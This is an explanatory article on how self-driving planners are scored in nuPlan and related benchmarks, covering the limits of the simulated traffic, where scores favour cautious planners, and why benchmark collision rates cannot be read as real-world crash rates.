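The time-to-collision check assumes constant speed and heading, so a planner gets full marks for following another car at 15 m/s with a gap of only 3 metres. If the car ahead braked at 6 m/s², the gap would close within one second, before many drivers had reacted. The IDM formula gives a desired gap of 23.5 metres at this speed. The check detects the danger only if the car ahead brakes during the scenario.

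The check also misses the risk that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will step into the road. The pedestrian's speed is zero, so the check treats them as if they will stay there. A planner can therefore pass a crowded bus stop at full speed without losing points, although a careful driver would slow down.

PDM-Closed makes the same assumption when it forecasts traffic, and an experiment by Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-ASSIST*, suggests how much this can matter. They let the planner choose from 8,505 possible trajectories instead of 15. These were the results on Val14 with replayed traffic:

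| Proposals | CLS-NR | At-fault collisions | Time-to-collision | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 92.5 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| 8,505 | 77.8 | 91.9 | 62.9 | 95.6 | 78.7 |

With far more options, PDM-Closed made more progress but lost about four times as many points for collisions. Sharan and colleagues suspect that the constant-speed forecast caused this. Among thousands of trajectories, some will look safe only because the forecast is wrong, and a planner that searches for the highest score tends to find them. The new options also included different following distances and acceleration limits, so some were probably more aggressive, but PDM-Closed checked every option for collisions and still chose unsafe ones.

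### Pedestrians that the cameras would miss

A child standing between two parked cars may be hard for a car's sensors to detect. nuPlan gives the planner a finished list of objects, so the planner doesn't have to detect anyone.

Karnchanachari and colleagues compared the detector that produced this list with a lighter one of the kind used in moving cars, using the F1 score, which falls with both missed objects and false detections. For pedestrians, the lighter detector scored 59.5 and the one behind the list scored 75.1. For ordinary cars, the scores were 72.0 and 86.2. Planners in nuPlan therefore work with better information than they could expect on the road.

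NAVSIM partly closes this gap, because its planners use real sensor data and can lose points for hitting someone they failed to detect. But both nuPlan and NAVSIM check for collisions only against labelled objects, so a planner loses no points for hitting a pedestrian the labelling software missed.

### How simulated traffic distorts the result

Replayed cars follow their recorded paths and drive into an ego vehicle that is in the way. Pedestrians follow their recorded paths even in reactive simulations, so a planner can collide with a pedestrian who walks in front of the ego vehicle without reacting to it.

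The IDM cars react only to what is ahead of them in their own lane, which makes them too passive in some situations and too aggressive in others. When the ego vehicle cuts in front of an IDM car, the IDM car brakes and lets it in, so a planner can merge aggressively without penalty. But while the ego vehicle is still in the next lane, the IDM car ignores it, even if the two lanes are about to merge. Peng and colleagues show a junction where an IDM car keeps strictly to the middle of its lane and turns into the ego vehicle's path, although a human driver would have steered around the ego vehicle.

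Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, examined how often such problems affect the results. They went through the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60 and looked for the cause:

| Cause of the low score | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
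| An object suddenly appeared | 7 |
| An IDM car drove dangerously, for example through a red light | 8 |
| The planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6 |
| Collision while merging | 4 |

The first three causes are faults of the simulation, and they account for 28 of the 51 scenarios. Hallgarten and colleagues also attribute the four merging collisions to the IDM cars' failure to notice vehicles beside them. PDM-Closed is 8 points short of a perfect score on Val14 with reactive traffic. The 28 scenarios can explain at most 2.5 of those points, though that is a large difference among the best planners.

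### Why the human driver scores only 80

The clearest sign of a traffic problem is the score of the recorded human path, which Dauner and colleagues submitted as if it came from a planner:

| | CLS-NR | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 94 | 80 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Closed scores about the same as the human driver in replayed traffic and 12 points higher in reactive traffic. This lead doesn't show that PDM-Closed is safer than a human, because the human's score of 80 comes from replaying a recorded path, which cannot react to other cars. Suppose two cars are waiting at a light, 5 metres apart. In the recording, both accelerate at 2 m/s², and the human in the second car starts one second after the first. If the first car is replaced by an IDM car that accelerates at only 1 m/s², the replayed human runs into it after about five and a half seconds, whereas a real driver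 would have waited.

In replayed traffic, the other road users move as they did around the human, so the traffic model can't have caused the loss of 6 points. Controller drift probably caused some of it. Other possible causes are labelling errors, the slightly oversized rectangle around the car, speeding and passes that really were close. Speeding lowers the score by less than 1 point, since the human path averages 97 on the speed-limit measure, which makes up a quarter of the weighted average.

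Both modes use the same controller, so the further 14-point drop comes from putting a fixed path into traffic that no longer matches it. Drift may add a little to this drop, because a small deviation can matter more when other cars are in unexpected places. Even so, the controller can account for at most the 6 points lost in replayed traffic, less than half of the further drop.

### Learned traffic in nuPlan-R

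nuPlan-R, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, replaces the IDM cars with a model that learned from recorded traffic. The model controls only the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, which the software selects by distance, relative speed and difference in heading. All the others replay the recording. In the team's tests, the resulting traffic had a mix of times-to-collision much closer to real traffic, whereas IDM cars kept unusually far out of trouble.

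The benchmark adds two measures to the CLS. The **success rate** is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, which means the planner had no serious collision, stayed on the road and avoided other major failures. The **all-core pass rate** is the share of scenarios in which every main measure is above 0.5. On this second measure, a single near miss or uncomfortable manoeuvre is enough to fail a scenario, even if the planner makes good progress.

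On Test14-random, the human path's score rose from 76 with IDM traffic to 94 with learned traffic. The ranking of the eight planners stayed the same, with PDM-Closed first in both. On Test14-hard it changed considerably:

| Planner | CLS, IDM traffic | CLS, learned traffic | Success rate (%) | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 47.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 80.9 | 46.7 |
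| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 | 84.2 | 64.7 |
| IDM | 62.3 | 57.5 | 67.7 | 43.5 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Raster planner | 52.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 | 36.4 |
| Urban Driver | 49.1 | 55.7 | 65.1 | 40.8 |
| GC-PGP | 42.8 | 46.1 | 55.5 | 29.8 |
| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 | 91.5 | 78.7 |

Diffusion Planner and PlanTF, which both learn from human driving, overtook the two PDM planners. PDM-Closed lost 8 points when only the traffic changed, which supports the suspicion that planners built on the IDM formula benefit from traffic that follows the same formula. Test14-hard consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed had done badly. That partly explains its low rank, but not the 8-point drop, because both columns use the same scenarios.

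In learned traffic, PlanTF has a higher CLS than PDM-Closed but a slightly lower success rate, with a major failure in 21% of the scenarios compared with 19% for PDM-Closed. Its higher CLS comes from driving better in the other scenarios. A reader who cares mainly about serious failures would have little reason to prefer either planner.

nuPlan-R may also favour planners that imitate humans. Most of its cars still replay the recording, and they fit best around an ego vehicle that does what the human did. This would help to explain the human path's return to 94, the same score as in fully replayed traffic on Val14.

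Hagedorn and colleagues got partly different results with SMART, another learned traffic model, which controls all the surrounding vehicles. Nearly all planners scored lower than in IDM traffic. Imitation planners got worse in simple scenarios and rule-based planners in harder ones, although many planners handled lane changes and turns better than in IDM traffic. Planners trained in closed loop were the most stable. Both studies found that IDM traffic gives rule-based planners scores that are too high in difficult scenarios, but their results for imitation planners differ, so a planner's rank still depends on which traffic model the test uses.

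### Construction sites, accidents and forced lane changes

Better simulated traffic doesn't expose a planner's weaknesses if the scenarios are too easy. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, yet it scores above 90 on Val14. Hallgarten and colleagues searched Val14 for scenarios where the route required a lane change and PDM-Closed scored badly, and found none.

The interPlan benchmark consists of 80 altered nuPlan scenarios. It has ten scenarios for each of five hazards: a construction site, an accident, jaywalkers, a parked vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and a parked vehicle that the ego vehicle can pass only by using the oncoming lane. The other 30 require lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic. Some of the simulated drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others wait until it has fully merged.

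The team also adapted the score. A planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle receives zero, the share of required lane changes that it completes counts towards the average, and driving in the oncoming lane carries no penalty where it is necessary. The planners had no training on the altered scenarios. The last three columns cover only the lane-change scenarios:

| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Lane-change score | Reached the right lane (%) | No at-fault collision (%) |
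|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 | 62 | 0 | 100 |
| IDM | 77 | 31 | 61 | 0 | 100 |
| IDM with lane changes | 75 | 31 | 54 | 52 | 80 |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 37 | 33 | 93 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 25 | 28 | 40 | 43 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 14 | 30 | 87 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 47 |

PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, but it was still the best planner. It scored 18 at construction sites, 9 when it had to overtake, and 0 at accident sites, where it stopped behind the crashed cars and stayed there.

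In scenarios with jaywalkers, PDM-Closed scored 48, while the simpler IDM planner scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues explain that PDM-Closed evaluates speeds only two seconds ahead, which was not far enough to avoid a collision in two scenarios. Dauner and colleagues describe a four-second simulation, but the planner's emergency brake also looks only two seconds ahead. In a third scenario, PDM-Closed swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of letting them cross, which counts as a success under the rules.

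With ten scenarios of each type, one failure can change a result by 10 points, but the drop from 92 to 42 is far too large to be chance. Newer planners also struggle. Hagedorn and colleagues ran interPlan's lane-change scenarios with SMART traffic on several planners, including CaRL, which scores above 90 on Val14. All of them had trouble in the hardest of these scenarios. The rule-based planners got worse gradually and kept their basic behaviour reasonable, while the learned ones failed abruptly.

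Hallgarten's team enabled PDM-Closed to change lanes by combining it with a language model that decides when to merge, overtake or wait. With Llama-7B, the interPlan score rose from 42 to 53 and the car reached the right lane in 43% of the lane-change scenarios, but it now caused collisions in 13% of them. With GPT-3.5, the interPlan score was only 40.

Other researchers have since extended these tests. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a version of interPlan with 335 altered scenarios. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned traffic model to simulate attacks by one or two cars, such as cutting in or blocking the road together. It then trains the planner against these attacks while keeping it close to its original behaviour, because a planner trained only on attacks may become too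 cautious in normal traffic.

### Do the scores reward caution?

Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures reward conservative driving. In the interPlan lane-change results, for example, PDM-Closed never completed the task but scored 62, while the version of IDM that can change lanes succeeded about half the time and scored 54. These results give a developer who wants the highest score a reason to remove the ability to change lanes.

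This preference is partly justified. The planner that changed lanes also caused a collision in 20% of the scenarios, which no passenger would accept in return for reaching the correct lane. But a car that cannot change lanes may miss its exit or stop behind a broken-down lorry, with traffic approaching from behind. A 15-second test that doesn't penalize a car for being hit from behind won't detect these dangers.

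A high average can also come mostly from scenarios where caution is enough. nuPlan's IDM baseline scored 0.73 overall with replayed traffic. It scored 0.99 behind a long vehicle, where it only had to follow, but 0.30 in scenarios where a pedestrian was waiting to cross. None of the other three baselines scored higher in those pedestrian scenarios. The published breakdown doesn't show whether the baselines hit people, waited too long or collided with replayed pedestrians who couldn't react.

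### The case for simple rules

The main advantage of written rules is that anyone can check them. Hallgarten's team could sort 51 low scores by cause because each came from a specific rule at a specific moment in the simulation. A neural network that scored driving might detect tailgating or a dangerous swerve, but its mistakes would be harder to find.

The individual measures are also more informative than the total. interPlan's total doesn't show that PDM-Closed never reached the right lane, but a separate column does. nuPlan-R's pass rate shows uneven driving using the same measures that make up the CLS. The checks can also serve as a warning while the car is driving. Sharan and colleagues found that PDM-Closed's predicted scores were a fairly reliable sign of which scenarios it would do badly in.

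Later versions have closed several of the gaps. The EPDMS adds checks for red lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and interPlan gives no points to a car that stays stuck behind an obstacle. But neither checks whether the car obeys stop signs or penalizes a planner that causes a rear-end crash.

Replacing the traffic model makes results harder to compare. PlanTF, for example, scores 60 or 73 on the same hard scenarios depending on how the surrounding cars are simulated. A learned traffic model can also make results harder to repeat, because it may behave differently in each run. Hagedorn and colleagues avoid this by always choosing the movement with the highest probability under SMART. This makes every run identical, but the simulated drivers never make moves that are unlikely under the model, such as suddenly cutting in.

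## What does a high score say about how often a planner crashes?

The planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition had an at-fault collision about every 10 to 20 minutes of simulated driving, based on its published collision value of 0.988 out of 1. We can't infer from this how often the planner would crash on a real road. The benchmark is also far too small to establish a low crash rate, even for a planner that never collides in it.

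### From a collision value to collisions per hour

A scenario's collision value is 0 with the full penalty, 0.5 with the half penalty for hitting a single object, and 1 with no at-fault collision. Karnchanachari and colleagues publish only the average over all scenarios. If $f_0$ is the share of scenarios with a value of 0 and $f_{0.5}$ the share with 0.5, the winner's average in replayed traffic gives

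$$f_0 + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{0.5} = 1 - 0.988 = 0.012$$

If every collision received the full penalty, the winner collided in 1.2 scenarios per 100. If every one received the half penalty, it collided in 2.4 per 100. A scenario lasts 15 seconds, so an hour of simulation contains 240 of them:

$$0.012 \times 240 \approx 2.9, \qquad 0.024 \times 240 \approx 5.8$$

The winner therefore had a collision in roughly 3 to 6 scenarios per simulated hour. The number of collisions may be slightly higher, because a scenario with several collisions counts only once here.

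The same steps give these ranges for the top four teams:

| Team | Value, replayed traffic | Per hour | Value, reactive traffic | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.988 | 2.9–5.8 | 0.993 | 1.7–3.4 |
| AutoHorizon | 0.963 | 8.9–17.8 | 0.965 | 8.4–16.8 |
| AID | 0.939 | 14.6–29.3 | 0.969 | 7.4–14.9 |
| Pegasus | 0.926 | 17.8–35.5 | 0.946 | 13.0–25.9 |

A value of 0.926 means a collision every two to three and a half minutes. All four teams did better in reactive traffic, and AID's collision rate halved. Either the replayed cars caused some of the collisions, or the reactive cars yielded too readily.

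The hourly collision rate that a score implies also depends on how long each scene lasts. FlowR2A, a camera-based planner, has a collision value of 98.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM, the same as the winner's on nuPlan. But a NAVSIM scene lasts only four seconds, so an hour contains 900 scenes, and a value of 98.8 corresponds to 11 to 22 scenes with a collision per hour. The two planners' hourly rates are not comparable, because NAVSIM also leaves out the easy scenes.

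### Why this is not a road crash rate

These rates cannot be taken literally, because the same conversion gives an implausibly high rate for human drivers. *PlanScope* (2024) reports that the replayed human path avoids at-fault collisions in only 98.76% of cases, which converts to at least 3 collisions per hour. At that rate, Motional's 31 cars would have caused about 3,800 crashes while recording the 1,282 hours of nuPlan data.

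The drivers did not actually crash like this, so most of these collisions must come from the simulation. The winner's collision value is about the same as the human path's, so it doesn't show how many of the winner's collisions were its own mistakes.

Replayed traffic adds false collisions, although the at-fault rule filters out many of them. *AETHER* (2026) tested four planners in a different simulator, with both replayed and reactive traffic. With replayed traffic, 39 to 47% of the drives ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed car rear-ended the ego vehicle. Over 656 pairs of drives, reactive traffic cut the collisions that were not the planner's fault from 195 to 9. At-fault collisions went from 113 to 139, a difference that may be due to chance. Replayed traffic therefore badly distorted the total collision count but had much less effect on the at-fault count. *TreeIRL* (2025)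 treats rear-end collisions in nuPlan as a sign of how far a planner lags behind the human driver, not as a measure of safety.

The mix of scenarios also differs from ordinary driving. Motional chose the competition's 14 scenario types to cover different situations, including easy ones such as standing still in traffic. Val14 has up to 100 scenarios of each type, however common that type is on the road. Suppose a planner collides in 7% of the scenarios that start with a left turn and in 0.5% of all others. With equal numbers of each type, its overall collision rate is 0.96%. If left turns made up 2% of real driving, the rate would be 0.63%. Other differences could make the real rate higher, since nuPlan contains no night driving or heavy rain.

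Finally, the collision value ignores severity, whereas road statistics separate crashes by whether they damaged a car, injured someone or killed someone.

### What a perfect run would prove

A planner that drove all 1,118 Val14 scenarios without a collision could still have a true collision rate above zero. A planner that collides in one scenario out of 1,000 on average would have about a one-in-three chance of completing all 1,118 without a collision.

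The rule of three gives an upper limit for such cases. If a planner collides with probability $p$ in each scenario, and the scenarios are independent, its chance of completing $n$ of them without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a planner completes all 1,118 Val14 scenarios without a collision, the upper limit on its collision rate is $3/1118$, or about 0.27% per scenario. The scenarios total about 4.66 hours, so the limit per hour is $3/4.66$, or about 0.64 collisions. If the true rate were any higher, a run without collisions would happen less than 5% of the time.

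At an average of 25 mph, 4.7 hours of driving covers about 116 miles. A perfect run would therefore be compatible with an average of one collision every 39 miles. The real distance is probably shorter because the car stands still or crawls in several of the scenario types, and that would make the limit weaker.

Even this limit depends on the generous assumptions that the scenarios are independent and that the planner is new to them. Scenarios from the same recording may share a street, traffic conditions and labelling errors, so they are not fully independent. Val14 is also public, and a developer who kept adjusting a planner until it stopped colliding there would learn little about how often it collides elsewhere. Even if both assumptions held, the limit would apply only to nuPlan's mix of scenarios and its simulated traffic.

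No planner discussed so far comes close to a perfect run. PDM-Closed's collision value on Val14 corresponds to about 21 scenarios with a collision, if each received the full penalty. That is 4.5 per hour (95% confidence interval about 2.8 to 6.9).

### How many miles does it take on real roads?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by statistics alone. They wrote the report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. For a test without any failures, Kalra and Paddock used the same formula as above. They compared the cars with US drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the results below are for 95% confidence:

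| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

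A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the failure rate takes longer for safer cars because they fail less often.

Even the smallest figure in the table, 1.6 million miles, is more than 13,000 times the distance in Val14. Testing on all 1,282 hours of nuPlan recordings would not be enough either. At 25 mph they cover about 32,000 miles, so a run with no collisions would only show that the planner's collision rate is at most one every 10,700 miles. The human drivers in the RAND comparison had one reported crash every 526,000 miles.

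One objection is that these calculations treat the car as if nothing were known about it before the test. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited the RAND problem with colleagues argues that nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions. Road miles should therefore add to the confidence developers already have. Simulation results could contribute to that earlier confidence, but their weight should depend on how closely simulated collisions match real ones, which nuPlan can't measure.

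### Waymo's crash record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, too few for conclusions about injuries or deaths. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It publishes this comparison, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
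|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The human crash rates it uses for comparison come from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where it operates: Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, used this approach.

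The human crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The company acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists, and it does not yet have enough miles to draw a separate conclusion about deaths. Its mileage is close to RAND's figure of 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. The difference in injury rates is so large that far fewer miles are enough to establish it.

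Waymo's data also show how much nuPlan's definition of a collision matters. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Of its roughly 180 crashes with a reported injury, 88 were front-to-rear crashes between vehicles. nuPlan would ignore any in which the other car hit the ego vehicle from behind. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes was 48% below the human rate, the smallest reduction among the crash types with a clear difference.

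Crash severity matters just as much. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Such contacts usually cause only dents and scratches, but nuPlan gives a scenario zero if the ego vehicle is at fault for even so light a contact with another car.

Waymo's record also reflects the whole service, including its sensors, its maps and the staff who advise the cars remotely. nuPlan tests only the planner, so even an exact measure of how often the planner collides would not give the car's crash rate.

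### What are 1,118 scenarios enough for?

Val14 is large enough to rank planners that differ clearly. If one planner collides in 1% of the scenarios and another in 3%, the expected counts are 11 and 34, and chance rarely produces a difference that large. At 1% and 2%, the expected counts are 11 and 22, and a standard test would detect the difference only about half the time. Running both planners on the same scenarios helps somewhat, because some scenarios are hard for both.

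The full score can reveal smaller differences than collisions alone, because it also uses measures that vary in every scenario, such as progress. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's score by 3.4 points in replayed traffic on Val14, and that this gain passed statistical checks that allow for similarities between scenarios from the same recording. But the planner also stayed on the road more often and made more progress, so the higher score does not by itself show that it crashed less.

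A benchmark of this size is also useful for finding faults, because a single failure can be informative. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) collected all 68 Val14 scenarios in which the learned Diffusion Planner collides in reactive traffic, and used them to test a safety filter for that planner. A developer can replay each case, find out what went wrong and check whether a change fixes it. Waymo similarly reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

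Neither use requires the simulated collision rate to match the real one, but certifying a low crash rate does. Researchers could test whether the rates match by using nuPlan to score several planners whose crash records on the road are known. Dauner and colleagues ran all their experiments in nuPlan, so they have no road record to compare with PDM-Closed's score of 93. Even if the scores predicted crash rates, a test would have to cover about 1.6 million miles without a collision to show that a planner crashes no more often than the human drivers in the RAND comparison.
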